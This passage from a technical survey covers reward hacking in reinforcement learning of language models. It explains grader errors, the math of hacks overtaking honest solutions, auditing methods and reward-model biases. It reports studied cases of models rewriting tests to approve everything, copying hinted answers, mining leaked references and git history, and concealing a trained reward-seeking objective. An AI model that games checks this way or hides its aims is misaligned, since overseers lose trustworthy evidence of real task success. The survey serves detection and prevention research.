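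This reasoning requires the errors to be random, meaning the grader is equally likely to accept any wrong answer and equally likely to reject any right one. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) cites experiments in which Plesner and colleagues flipped rewards at random, with new flips on each pass through the data. Flipping up to 15% of the rewards did little harm to training.

A policy can keep improving under random grading errors even when most of the rewarded rollouts are wrong. Suppose the grader accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, and the policy solves 5% of its tasks. Accepted wrong answers make up 9.5% of all rollouts and accepted right answers 4.5%, so about two thirds of the rewarded rollouts are wrong. But a right answer receives nine times as much reward on average as a wrong one. The share of wrong answers among rewarded rollouts is therefore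 a poor measure of the harm a grader will do.

### Errors that a response can trigger

*Checking the Checkers* calls a grader's error systematic if something in the response triggers it, such as a certain word or layout. Training can teach a policy to include such a trigger. The error is exploitable if the policy produces the trigger often enough for training to reinforce it.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) describes training runs with false positives of this kind. When the word "python" always triggered a false positive, training collapsed. When it did so 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not collapse completely. At 50%, the policy did not exploit the trigger, and training was only slightly slower than with a correct grader. This is probably because a wrong answer with the trigger then earned half as much on average as a right one, so a policy that could solve the tasks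 earned more by solving them.

The type of trigger mattered too. When the grader accepted any wrong answer that contained "Certainly", or any whose numerical error fell within a given range, the policy got stuck at a mediocre level but did not collapse. An auditor who reports only an overall error rate would miss these differences.

### Two behaviours with the same reward

A hack that always works earns the same reward as an honest solution, so which one the policy learns depends on how often it produces each at the start. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) gives a small example that shows why.

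Consider one task and three types of response: honest solutions (G), hacks that the grader accepts (H), and responses that it rejects (N). The policy has an adjustable score θ for each type and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

p_G = e^θ_G / (e^θ_G + e^θ_H + e^θ_N), and likewise for H and N

The mean reward J is p_G + p_H. Raising θ_G increases p_G at rate p_G(1 − p_G) and decreases p_H at rate p_G × p_H, so J rises at rate p_G(1 − J). By the same reasoning, raising θ_H increases J at rate p_H(1 − J). Gradient ascent moves each score at the rate at which it improves J. The logarithm of p_H/p_G equals θ_H − θ_G, so it changes at rate

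(1 − J)(p_H − p_G)

Suppose the policy starts with p_H = 0.15 and p_G = 0.05. Then J is 0.20 and the rate is 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.08, which is positive, so hacks become more likely relative to honest solutions. In a hundred rollouts, about 15 are hacks and 5 are honest solutions. Each of these gets the same advantage, but three times as many raise the score for hacking as raise the score for solving the task honestly.

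Following these rates forward gives the rest of the path:

| Mean reward | Hacks | Honest solutions | Hacks per honest solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 15% | 5% | 3 |
| 0.65 | 56% | 9% | 6 |
| 0.90 | 83% | 7% | 12 |
| 0.99 | 96.5% | 2.5% | 39 |

Honest solutions become more common at first, because both accepted types gain probability as the rejected type loses it. Honest solutions peak at about 9% and then decline while the reward keeps rising. Someone who checked correctness only early in the run would see it improving. If the starting probabilities of the two accepted types were swapped, honest solutions would become dominant by the same margins.

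### When behaviours share weights

In the toy example each type of response has its own score. A language model produces all of them with the same weights, so an update that favours one also affects the others. Moya and colleagues' main proposition covers this general case. For each type, let s be the gradient of the logarithm of its total probability, which is the direction in which to move the weights to make that type more common. Let q be the share of accepted responses that are hacks. That share grows exactly when

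(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

The second term reflects the advantage of already being common. It is never negative, and it grows with q if the gradients stay the same. The first term can have either sign. It is positive when the changes that favour honest solutions over rejected responses favour hacks even more. For example, learning to put the answer in the required format might help a copied answer more than one the policy had to work out.

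A hack that starts out rarer than correct responses can therefore overtake them, which cannot happen in the toy example. Moya and colleagues showed this in a small simulated decision problem. When hacks made up 30% of accepted responses at the start, their share grew, and correctness rose and then fell. When they started at 10%, correctness improved throughout the recorded period, and when they started at 50%, it fell throughout. The proposition assumes a fixed grader that never rejects a correct response, and training that follows the exact gradient in infinitely small steps.

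Moya and colleagues tested the idea on a language model with a digit-replacement task. The prompt gives a rule such as "1 becomes 12, 2 becomes 21" and six digits to convert, so the answer has twelve digits. The grader checks only the last two. Each prompt also contains a hint with the correct last two digits and at least one earlier error, so a policy that copies the hint earns full reward for a wrong answer.

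They first finetuned Qwen2-0.5B, a model with half a billion weights, on a mixture of correct solutions, copied hints and rejected answers. They then trained it with GRPO for 20 rounds of 16 responses each. On test prompts, the share of answers the grader accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share of correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. Both changes occurred in all five repetitions. A second finetuning mixture gave the same pattern.

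The toy formula predicts the direction of this result but not its size. Hacks started at 39.1% of responses, only slightly ahead of correct answers at 30.5%. A toy policy starting from those figures would still answer correctly about 27% of the time when acceptance reached 99.4%. Shared weights probably explain much of the difference, though the real run also averaged over many prompts and took finite, noisy steps.

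### Auditing accepted answers

Moya and colleagues also prove that the training record alone, even with every prompt, response, reward and gradient, cannot in general show which accepted answers are wrong. The grader gives the same reward to a hack and an honest solution, so the record would be identical if the labels "hack" and "honest" were swapped. Knowledge of the task can distinguish them, and so can an audit that checks some accepted answers for correctness.

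The correction uses these audits during training. It estimates which change to the weights would make the audited hacks more common, removes the part of that change that would also alter the overall acceptance rate, and moves the weights in the opposite direction. In the digit task, auditing every accepted response brought correctness to 97.2%. Auditing a random quarter of them brought it to 95.2%, with about 72 audits per run instead of 293.

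Removing part of the change made little difference to the final result. A plain correction without that part reached 98.4% with full auditing and 96.1% with a quarter as much, though more slowly. Most of the improvement seems to have come from the audit labels. Every accepted response also had a chance of being audited, so audits could eventually catch any kind of hack. A short program could supply perfect labels for this task, but few real tasks allow that.

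*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) examines how much auditing is enough when a stronger grader checks only some rollouts. On LeetCode programming problems, one form of correction failed to suppress hacking with an audit budget of 0.1 but succeeded with 0.2. Multiplying the correction by 3.1 made it succeed at 0.1. The paper predicted before 16 training runs whether hacking would be suppressed, and 13 of the predictions were right. Auditing therefore suppresses hacking only if the penalty for the hacks it finds outweighs the reward that hacks earn elsewhere in the run.

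### Language-model judges and rubrics

Many tasks have no test suite, so developers have an LLM judge grade the response, often against a rubric (a list of criteria). The judge's errors are likely to be systematic because the response's style, length and claims can all affect its verdict.

To measure these errors, an auditor needs an oracle, which is an independent way to check whether a response is correct. For code, the oracle can be a thorough set of tests, and for mathematics it can be a known answer. The auditor runs the judge and the oracle on the same responses, then calculates a from the responses that are wrong according to the oracle and b from those that are correct. Calculating a separately for different kinds of wrong response shows whether the errors are systematic. An overall rate of 2% is much more worrying if every wrong response the judge accepts opens with the same sentence.

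Some of the wrong responses should be deliberately worthless, such as an empty answer, a single punctuation mark, a repetition of the question, or a bare claim that the task is done. A policy can easily learn to produce any of these, so it matters if a judge accepts them even rarely. If a judge is tested on 300 such responses and rejects them all, the auditor can be about 95% confident that it accepts fewer than 1% of responses like them.

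When Rajan ran the repair tests, about half of the judge's checkable verdicts that a test blocked an exploit were wrong. In the three runs where Rajan had first tried to discard tests that failed on the correct fix, 16 of 42 such verdicts were still wrong, because the test passed on both the correct fix and the exploit. These figures are shares of the judge's positive verdicts. Calculating *a* would also require the number of cases where the judge correctly said that a test would not work.

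A stronger judge may not solve the problem if the policy is equally strong. In an exploratory study, Zhang had two frontier models judge wrong programs that had passed a weak test suite. Even the best-scoring judge did far worse on errors made by frontier models than on errors made by a weaker model. The study used only two judges and one benchmark, which is too few for a general conclusion, but it suggests that auditors should test a judge on outputs from the policy it will grade.

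Rubrics do not remove these errors. Zhang cites work by Mahmoud and colleagues in which policies exploited rubrics more as training went on. A judge's error rate measured before the run can therefore underestimate its error rate at the end, even if the judge has not changed.

### What reaches the grader

A sound grader still gives wrong rewards if the training software passes it the wrong input. The software might cut off a long answer, omit the reference solution, or send the policy's private reasoning along with its final answer. None of these faults appears in the grader's code or prompt. To find them, an auditor has to save the exact input the grader received for a sample of rollouts and compare it with what the designers intended.

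A judge that is given the policy's reasoning can reward it for sounding convincing, and training then makes such reasoning more common whether or not it reflects how the policy reached its answer. The reasoning would also become weaker evidence for anyone who later reads it to look for hacks. One way to check whether the judge receives the reasoning is to place a unique string in the reasoning part of a trial rollout and search the judge's input for it.

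In the environment from *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), the policy can rewrite the test that grades it. The task is to combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. The policy receives a solution file and a test file, and it can edit both. It earns reward if the returned test passes, even if it has altered the test to approve everything or changed the target to an easier number. Comparing the returned files with the originals reveals both hacks. Khalifa and colleagues also score each expression against the original problem, so they know the true reward for every rollout, but they don't train the policy on it.

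### Leaky tests that did little harm

Zhang directly tested whether a weak test suite harms training. The experiment used MBPP, a collection of short Python problems with about three tests each, and MBPP+, a related project with about 105 further tests per problem. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on 250 problems, using either the original tests or the extra tests as the grader. Everything else was the same, and each version ran five times for 400 steps. Zhang fixed the main comparison and its pass mark in advance.

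On 292 problems not used in training, the model trained with the better tests scored 0.20 percentage points higher than the one trained with the weaker tests. The 90% confidence interval was −0.42 to +0.74, within the 1.5-point limit Zhang had set. Both trained models improved on the starting model. The experiment could not reliably detect a gap between 0.2 and 1.5 points, so it puts an upper limit on the harm from the weaker tests but does not show that there was none.

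The weak tests did reward wrong code. Zhang reviewed all 2,821 rewarded rollouts that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones, and judged the code wrong in 47.6% of them. In most of the rest, the extra tests were faulty or the program ran out of time. But the share of rewarded rollouts that failed the extra tests hardly changed during training, from 14.5% in the first quarter to 15.2% in the last.

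This is probably because the errors were ordinary bugs, each specific to one problem, so learning one would not help the policy earn reward on another problem. The untrained model already made most of them. For the problem with the largest persistent group of errors, all 55 wrong programs were different. On the problems where the grader most often accepted wrong programs, the policy also rarely found a correct solution, so there was little correct behaviour for the errors to displace.

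The damage may be concentrated where the tests were weakest. On 47 of the unused problems with known leaks, the model trained with better tests scored 1.6 points higher. Zhang made this comparison after seeing the data, and five problems account for 60% of the difference, so it is only a reason to investigate further.

A low-compute check before training predicted which problems would produce errors. Zhang sampled 16 solutions per problem from the starting model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. Across problems, this count had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of wrongly rewarded rollouts during training. In two other small models, the correlations were 0.81 and 0.70.

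### One hack that works everywhere

Countdown-Code gave a very different result because the same edit to the test file passes every problem. Even so, only two of the eight models that Khalifa and colleagues trained directly with RL learned to hack, while the other six got better at the arithmetic.

Khalifa and colleagues then finetuned those six models before RL on 15,599 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, selected because they passed the test. About 1.2% of the solutions, or fewer than 200, had passed by cheating. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct still hardly ever cheated after this finetuning. Within 100 steps of RL it had begun to exploit the test, and by the end it hacked 96.3% of problems while its true reward fell. But Llama-3.1-8B kept solving the problems without cheating, and two smaller models hacked less than 20% of the time.

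The finetuning texts also influenced which hack the model learned. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always replaced the test with one that approves everything. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to hack from RL alone, changed the target number instead.

The toy formula applies to one task at a time, so such a rare hack could lose to honest solutions on some problems and still be reinforced on others. On a problem the policy cannot solve, the hack is the only response that earns reward. o4-mini itself tended to cheat when it could not find a solution. Shared weights could then carry the hack over to problems the policy can solve. Khalifa and colleagues did not test this explanation directly, but it fits the fall in true reward.

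The habit also spread to other tasks. On HumanEval, a set of Python problems, an LLM judge flagged 38% of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's passing solutions as hacks, up from 3%. The model could not edit the tests in HumanEval, and its hacks mostly copied expected answers from the tests it could see.

Removing the cheating examples before finetuning kept hacking near zero throughout RL and gave the highest true reward of any method Khalifa and colleagues tried. Reducing the reward for detected hacks during RL also worked. Telling the model not to modify the tests reduced hacking too, but the stricter version of the instruction drove true reward to zero. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) used the same environment with 10% hacking examples, and the model again quickly learned the exploit when RL rewarded only the test result. Adding a second reward for resembling the example solutions kept hacking very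 low, even though some of those examples were hacks.

Zhang's check of 16 samples per problem worked for errors that the starting model already made often, but it could easily miss a hack like this one. If a policy tampers with the test in one rollout in a thousand, 16 samples have a 1.6% chance of including an instance of tampering. A training run with 512 rollouts per step, the size DeepSeek used, would produce an instance about every two steps and reward it each time.

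## Finding out what a reward model prefers

Investigators have to measure a reward model's preferences from its scores, or infer them from the human choices it was trained on. They can't find these preferences by reading its code, the way they can read a test suite to see what it checks.

### From choices to scores

A reward model learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, usually through the Bradley–Terry formula. If r(y) is the score of response y, then

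P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = sigmoid(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z)

Training adjusts the weights so that this formula gives the annotators' choices as high a probability as possible. Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and a response that scores 1 higher than the other has a 73% chance. The probability depends only on the gap, so a single score means nothing by itself. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) compared ten public reward models' scores for the same one-word answers. One model's scores averaged about −30 and another's about 17.

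The reward model also learns annotators' habits through the same formula. Suppose annotators pick the longer of two equally good responses 60% of the time. The best fit is then a score gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, in favour of longer responses. A habit that most annotators share becomes part of the score because, unlike random disagreements, it doesn't cancel out over many pairs.

Even a small gap can have a large effect on the policy. Suppose a group has eight equally good rollouts, four long and four short, and the long ones score 0.41 higher. The standard deviation of the rewards is about 0.2, so GRPO gives the long rollouts an advantage of +1 and the short ones −1. Four correct and four incorrect answers to a math problem would get the same advantages.

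### Editing one feature at a time

The most direct way to measure a preference is a paired edit. The investigator takes a few hundred responses, makes the same kind of change to each, such as turning a paragraph into a bulleted list, has the reward model score both versions, and averages the change in score. If the list adds 0.5, the Bradley–Terry formula implies that annotators would choose the version with the list about 62% of the time.

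If two versions of a response differ only by one edit, any change in the reward model's score must come from that edit. But an edit seldom changes only one feature. Adding a list, for example, also adds line breaks and often words, so the investigator needs a second edit that adds as many words without a list. The bigger weakness is that investigators can only test features they have already thought of.

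### Regression with length held fixed

Regression uses responses that already exist. The investigator labels each response for several features, then fits an equation that predicts the score from all of them. If length is one of the features, the coefficient for lists estimates how much higher a response with a list scores than an equally long one without a list. This takes less work than editing responses and covers many features, but it shows only correlation, and each coefficient depends on which other features are included.

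Christian and colleagues tested whether reward models give higher scores to common words. On a prompt asking for the best thing ever, common words scored significantly higher in all ten models. But common words also tend to be pleasant, and when the analysis held each word's emotional tone fixed, the effect remained significant in only two models. On a prompt asking for the worst thing ever, the same adjustment raised the number of models with a significant effect from seven to eight.

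A regression over thousands of responses can suggest which features matter, and paired edits can then test whether those features themselves change the score.

### Scoring every possible one-token answer

Christian and colleagues also used a method that requires no list of features. They asked each reward model one question, "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", and had it score every token in its vocabulary as the answer, which gave a complete ranking from best to worst. The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma.

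The rankings differed even between two models from the same developer. The model with 2 billion weights scored "LOVE" highest (4.56) and words for violence and slurs lowest. The model with 3 billion weights scored "freedom" highest (3.36) and mostly fragments of computer code lowest, but it gave its second-lowest score, −11.31, to "homosexuals". Christian and colleagues suggest that names of minority groups appear more often in the responses that annotators rejected as unsafe, so the reward model learned to give low scores to the names themselves.

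They also found traces of the pretrained base model in each reward model. Two reward models with the same base model ranked tokens more alike than their positions on a public leaderboard would predict. The effect was small, with a coefficient of 0.05 compared with 0.69 for leaderboard position.

A paired edit can change the question instead of the answer, for example by replacing "best" with "worst" in the prompt. The ranking of tokens would have reversed if the reward models had treated the two as opposites, but many tokens scored badly on both prompts, and a few, including "depends" and "impossible", scored well on both. A policy trained against such a model might learn to give non-committal answers whatever the question.

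The method is limited because policies rarely write one-token answers, and reward models learn from much longer ones. A low score for a code fragment is weak evidence of how the model would score a working program. The low scores for minority groups deserve more attention, because Christian and colleagues found the same pattern when they used optimization to search for high- and low-scoring sequences of several tokens.

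### Features nobody listed in advance

An investigator can look for patterns in the choices a reward model learned from instead of examining the model itself. An early method, *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), compresses preference data into written principles and has AI annotators test them. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead. For each pair of responses, it subtracts one response's embedding (a list of numbers that represents its meaning) from the other's. It then trains the SAE to rebuild these differences from 32 features, with about four active for each pair.

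A language model looks at five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes what distinguishes the responses. A second model applies that description to 300 other pairs, and Movva and colleagues drop any feature whose description does not match its activity. Finally, they fit the annotators' choices with a regression for each feature:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(α + βz + γℓ)

Here z is the strength of the feature in the difference between A and B, and ℓ is the difference in word count. The coefficient β measures the feature's link with being chosen, with length held fixed. Movva and colleagues convert it into a change in win rate, which is how much more or less often a response with the feature wins. They applied the method to seven public datasets, four of which appear here:

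| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate (points) | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Headings, lists and bold text | +19 | 45% |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 | 9% |
| Reddit | Gives a definite, unqualified answer | +8 | 12% |
| Community Alignment | Stresses sustainability | −34 | 13% |

LMArena's users vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content, while HH-RLHF's annotators prefer refusals of violent or illegal requests. Developers often mix the two datasets, which trains the reward model on contradictory choices. When Movva and colleagues relabelled the harmful examples in LMArena's data, safety on a reward-model benchmark rose by 37% with no loss in overall performance.

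The features explain much, but not all, of the annotators' behaviour. They predicted choices with a score of 0.672, where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.766 for a finetuned reward model. Their improvement over chance was about two thirds of the reward model's. One dataset includes annotators' written explanations of their choices. Of these explanations, 60.4% matched at least one feature active for the pair being compared, against 33.3% for features picked at random from the inactive ones.

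Movva and colleagues left out mathematics and coding questions because embeddings probably do not capture whether an answer is correct. They also warn that a feature can correlate with annotators' choices without causing them. This matters less when the goal is to predict a reward model, since a reward model can learn a correlation whether or not it is causal.

A dataset can also show preferences only about features that differ between the two responses in a pair. If both responses in every pair are formal, the annotators' choices contain no information about tone. The reward model will still score an informal response if the policy writes one, and nobody can work out that score from the data. For this reason, *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* examines the network itself, training SAEs inside a 7-billion-parameter reward model to find the features that most raise or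 lower its score.

### Predicting what the policy will learn from the data

None of these methods shows that a policy will pick up the preferences they find. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Anatomy of Post-Training* by making predictions from Dolci, a public collection of preference pairs, and then training Llama-3.1-8B on it. They used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which updates the policy on the pairs without a separate reward model.

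Bhalla and colleagues start with an SAE trained on the model's activations. They group SAE features that tend to fire together, and group the preference pairs by what their responses are about. For each group of pairs, they measure how much more often a group of features fires in the chosen response than in the rejected one. They then subtract the same measurement for the rest of the dataset, because chosen responses may trigger more features across the whole dataset simply by being longer. They keep an effect only if it has the same sign in both halves of the data.

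On prompts from Dolci, the predictions explained 90% of the variation in how much each feature group changed between rollouts from before and after DPO (R² = 0.9). A version of the method that looks for effects tied to a particular kind of prompt reached an R² of 0.58. This task is harder because such a kind of prompt often makes up only about 0.1% of the data.

The method also found that in some Dolci pairs, the chosen response complied with an unsafe request. As the analysis predicted, all four models tested, which had 7 to 70 billion parameters, complied with harmful requests more often after DPO. Other pairs favoured responses that flattered users who proposed speculative physics, or that included links when the topic was sensitive. Most of the links that the trained model then wrote didn't work.

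Preventing the policy from learning a behaviour was harder than predicting it. One approach subtracts a penalty from the reward,

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ s(x, y)

where s measures how strongly response y to prompt x shows the unwanted behaviour and λ sets the size of the penalty. The same formula with the opposite sign encourages a behaviour, and used this way to encourage refusals of harmful requests, it worked more consistently across the four models than filtering the data or altering activations. But when Bhalla and colleagues targeted one formatting habit, such as bold text, others such as tables and emoji usually declined too. For four behaviours tied to particular prompts, even the best intervention produced a statistically significant reduction only for the invented links.

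One of the other three behaviours was writing fan fiction on questionable themes. Bhalla and colleagues removed the matching pairs from the DPO data, but training still made the behaviour somewhat more common. They found a larger set of similar texts in the data for the earlier supervised finetuning. They suggest that other pairs rewarded fan fiction in general and strengthened the questionable kind too, though they did not test this.

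The R² of 0.9 probably overstates how well the method would work for RLHF. DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs, so the analysis covered exactly the texts that changed the model. In RLHF, the policy generates new responses throughout the run, and the reward model may score some of them highly even though no annotator judged anything like them.

### When two reward functions are equivalent

Bhalla and colleagues call their penalty "reward shaping", and they use it to change what the policy learns. Reinforcement-learning theory has a stricter notion, potential-based shaping, which changes the rewards without changing the best policy. Ng, Harada and Russell described it in 1999. Let s be the state before an action a, s′ the state after it, and γ a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. The shaped reward is

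r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The potential function Φ assigns each state a number. A rollout adds each state's potential on arrival and subtracts it on departure, so the intermediate terms cancel. If the potential is zero at the end, the discounted total is minus the starting state's potential, whatever the policy did in between.

Suppose a coding policy receives a reward of 1 for a finished repair, and three of the project's tests already pass when it starts. To encourage progress, a developer adds a line to the reward function that adds 0.1 each time a test begins to pass. The policy can then increase its reward without limit by repeatedly breaking and fixing a test. A second line that subtracts 0.1 whenever a test stops passing removes that incentive. A third line subtracts 0.1 for each test still passing at the end. With γ set to 1, the three lines are potential-based shaping,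 with Φ equal to 0.1 times the number of passing tests. Together they add −0.3 to every rollout. If the grader sums the rewards into one number per rollout, GRPO removes the −0.3 when it subtracts the group mean.

This code is easy to misjudge when read line by line. The first line looks like a reward for passing tests, but with the other two in place it does not change which policy is best. Deleting just the second line creates an exploit. The reader has to work out the total reward for a rollout, and the simplest way is to run the reward function on a few rollouts, including one that repeatedly breaks and repairs the same test.

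To compare two reward functions without being misled by shaping, Gleave and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced the EPIC distance. It first converts each reward function into a standard form, which *Pareto Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Diverse Expert Policy Generation* (2024) writes as

C(r)(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + E[γr(s′, A, S′) − r(s, A, S′) − γr(S, A, S′)]

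Here E is an average over randomly drawn states S and S′ and actions A. Adding a potential to r changes the first term and the average by equal and opposite amounts, so the standard form stays the same. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms, and the distance is √((1 − ρ)/2). The distance is 0 for rewards that differ only by shaping, a constant or a positive scale factor. It is about 0.71 for unrelated rewards and 1 for exact opposites.

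In Gleave and colleagues' experiments, the EPIC distance between equivalent rewards was less than 0.001. Learned rewards at a small distance from the true reward also produced policies that did well, even in a maze not used to learn the reward. But EPIC samples states independently, so it can pair states that never follow one another. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that EPIC then evaluates the learned reward on inputs unlike its training data, where its scores are unreliable.

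An EPIC distance of 0 does not guarantee that two training runs will produce the same model. Shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, but it can change how quickly a policy learns, and a real run stops before reaching the best policy. Scale can matter too. As Bhalla and colleagues note, the best policy under a penalty for straying from the starting model is proportional to

π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β)

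where π₀ is the starting model and β is the strength of the penalty. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so it lets the policy move further from the starting model.

Adding a constant to every score for a given prompt is the counterpart of shaping for a reward model that scores whole responses. It changes neither the Bradley–Terry probabilities nor GRPO's advantages, so an investigator comparing two such models should subtract each model's average score for a prompt from its scores for that prompt before checking whether the models agree.

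### A policy that exploited errors its grader did not have

Even someone who knows all of a reward model's preferences may not be able to predict what a policy will learn from it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) made up 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as overrating recipes that contain chocolate or marking down advice to see a doctor. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on synthetic documents, including news stories and paper abstracts, that described these errors as fact. They then used supervised finetuning on responses that exploited 47 of the errors, followed by RL against a simulated reward model that actually had those 47 errors but was indifferent to the other five.

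The trained model also exploited those five, as well as errors first described to it at test time. When a prompt included an article claiming that reward models prefer blocks of code, the model sometimes added a needless code block to its answer about an unrelated article. It did this less when the first article attributed the preference to someone else, such as mathematicians. Marks and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly, a form of reward-seeking.

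The documents alone hardly raised the rate of exploitation. It rose after the finetuning and RL, which produced much less exploitation when the policy had not first been trained on the documents. Someone who knew all 47 of the simulated reward model's errors would have had no reason to expect the other five, because the policy had learned about those from text it was trained on before RL.

Marks and colleagues also trained the model to conceal its objective, then asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. To succeed, a team had to trace the model's behaviour to its beliefs about reward-model errors and identify more than 90% of the 52 errors.

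| Team | Access | Route | Hours (researcher-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, training data, SAEs | An SAE feature led to the synthetic documents | 1.5 (1.5) |
| 2 | Weights, training data, SAEs | Odd replies and leftover tags in the finetuning data, then an SAE feature | 11 (31) |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but no SAEs | Clues from the model's replies and the RL data, then a text search | 6 (10) |
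| 4 | Sampling through an API only | Failed, with under 15% of the behaviours identified | 14+ (70+) |

One researcher on team 1 gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and looked at which SAE features it activated. One of those features was also active on the synthetic documents. Team 2 found a similar feature after cataloguing strange replies and finding tags for a hidden scratchpad. Marks and colleagues had accidentally left those tags in 44 of about 70,000 finetuning examples.

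Team 3 wrote the opening of the model's reply, phrased as if the model were planning what not to mention, and let the model continue. Some continuations mentioned reward models and an Oxford study. The team was planning to search the data for those terms, but first it searched for two invented names it had noticed in an RL rollout. By luck, one of the names also appeared in a synthetic document.

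All three successful teams found the answer in the training data. The pretraining sample they received had 4.5 million sequences, of which about 450 (0.01%) were synthetic documents. Marks and colleagues later showed that an ordinary search tool with no access to the audited model could also find these documents. When they searched for team 1's sentence, a synthetic document was the 20th result. SAEs still helped where such a search failed, for example when the investigator had only a transcript of the model putting chocolate in a recipe.

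Team 3 had the model's weights but only sampled from it, as team 4 did, so the main difference in access was that team 3 had the training data. That makes the data look very valuable, although the comparison covers only two teams, with different members. Team 4 could in principle have succeeded, because the model would describe the Oxford study and its errors to anyone who asked about it by name. Without the data, team 4 had too many possible explanations and could not rule out that developers had trained each odd behaviour directly.

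The three teams also received about 10,000 high-scoring RL rollouts. None of the rollouts showed the held-out behaviour the teams had to explain, which was ending poems with a verse about the poem itself. The teams could use the rollouts to see that RL had not directly reinforced this behaviour, but the explanation was in documents from before RL.

This audit was probably easier than a real one, because the documents stated the reward-model errors outright and sat next to each other in the data. A real model's training data may never state its objective. How researchers build a test model also affects how easy it is to audit. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) rebuilt three versions of one test model with differently generated training data, and interpretability tools revealed less about all three.

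## Checking rollouts with programmed rules during a run

An attack before training finds only the exploits that the attacker thinks of. During the run, the policy makes far more attempts than any attacker, and the saved rollouts record any exploits it finds. People can't read that many rollouts, but a program can search all of them for signs of trouble, such as a command that opens the grader's files or dozens of attempts with exactly the same score.

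Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) describe such an audit in detail in *Avalon-M1*. Their company, General Reasoning, trained a model with 120 billion weights to work in teams, in which one agent acts as chief executive and hires up to eight specialists. All the agents run on the same weights and share a workspace and a message board. Training covered 147 environments, including code repair, building software from scratch, forecasting and chemistry. Every token that any agent writes receives the same advantage, which depends on the team's total reward, so if one agent cheats the grader, the update also reinforces whatever the other agents were doing.

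### Four checks every few days

Zarov and colleagues audited the environments before launch and then kept auditing them from the rollouts. They ran a round every one to three days, each covering between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions, where a session is a team's attempt at one task. A program extracted one record per session, containing every tool result with its reward and metadata, every error, and the reason the session ended. The auditors then checked four things:

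- Events that should never happen in any environment, such as a session with two final results, a result accepted after the final one, or a reward that is not a finite number.
- The share of sessions lost to crashes in the environment or the infrastructure around it.
- Known patterns in tool calls and outputs, such as reading the grader's files, downloading from code-hosting sites, or running a script that goes through the test files one by one.
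- The distribution of scores. Many sessions at one exact score usually mean that a constant answer earns that much. For the three best sessions in each environment, the auditors also rebuilt the submitted work from its history of edits and checked what it really did.

They confirmed every finding in the raw event logs before acting on it.

Pattern searches catch only hacks that someone has written a pattern for. Rebuilding the highest-scoring sessions can expose a hack nobody expected, but with 147 environments it covers at most 441 sessions per round, or 0.4% to 4% of the total. It also misses any hack that earns only a middling score.

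Over the run, the team made 305 fixes in 114 environment repositories. The main categories were:

| Flaw | What went wrong | Main repair | Environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference leakage | Feedback, metadata or error messages contained the answer, the rubric or the names of hidden tests | Return only correctness, scores and counts | 60 |
| Constant-answer floors | One fixed answer earned much of the score | Give credit only for beating chance | 16 |
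| Delegation | A program supposedly built from scratch ran an existing one | Check the source and the build | 15 |
| Recoverable solutions | The solution was in a file, the version history or an online copy | Add tests only at grading, rewrite the history, restrict the network | 14 |
| Reward design | Reward grew with the number of tool calls, or passive play scored as well as winning | Reward only the final result, compare with passive play | 11 |
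| Lookup tables | A program stored the outputs for the public test cases | Generate new cases for each build | 2 |
| Lost sessions | Crashes, stalls and memory limits ended attempts early | Set explicit limits, recover from crashes | 49 |
| Misgrading and broken tasks | Wrong references, swapped arguments or impossible tasks | Correct or drop the task | 34 |
| Hidden results and false positives | Checks blocked honest work, or the agent could not see its results | Use warnings and reversible blocks | 23 |
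| LLM-grader failures | The judge timed out or gave no verdict | Run fixed checks first, limit retries | 11 |

Each row counts repositories with at least one fix of that kind, and a repository can appear in several rows. The counts measure how common each flaw was, but not how often the policy exploited it or how much reward the policy gained by doing so.

### Finding the answer instead of working it out

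Reference leakage was the most widespread flaw. In SWE-rebench V2, a public set of code-repair tasks, every failed submission returned the name and result of each hidden test. Someone who reads only the grader's scoring rule could easily miss this, because the rule may be sound.

Code-repair tasks also leaked solutions through git, which records the changes made to a project. SWE-smith inserted its bugs as uncommitted changes, so one git command restored the original working code. SWE-Gym and OpenSWE included each project's full history, including changes made after the task's starting point, so the agent could look up the developers' fix. In 519 of 2,698 MiMo tasks, the finished implementation was still on the main branch. Zarov and colleagues rebuilt each repository so that the agent could not reach anything later than the task's starting point.

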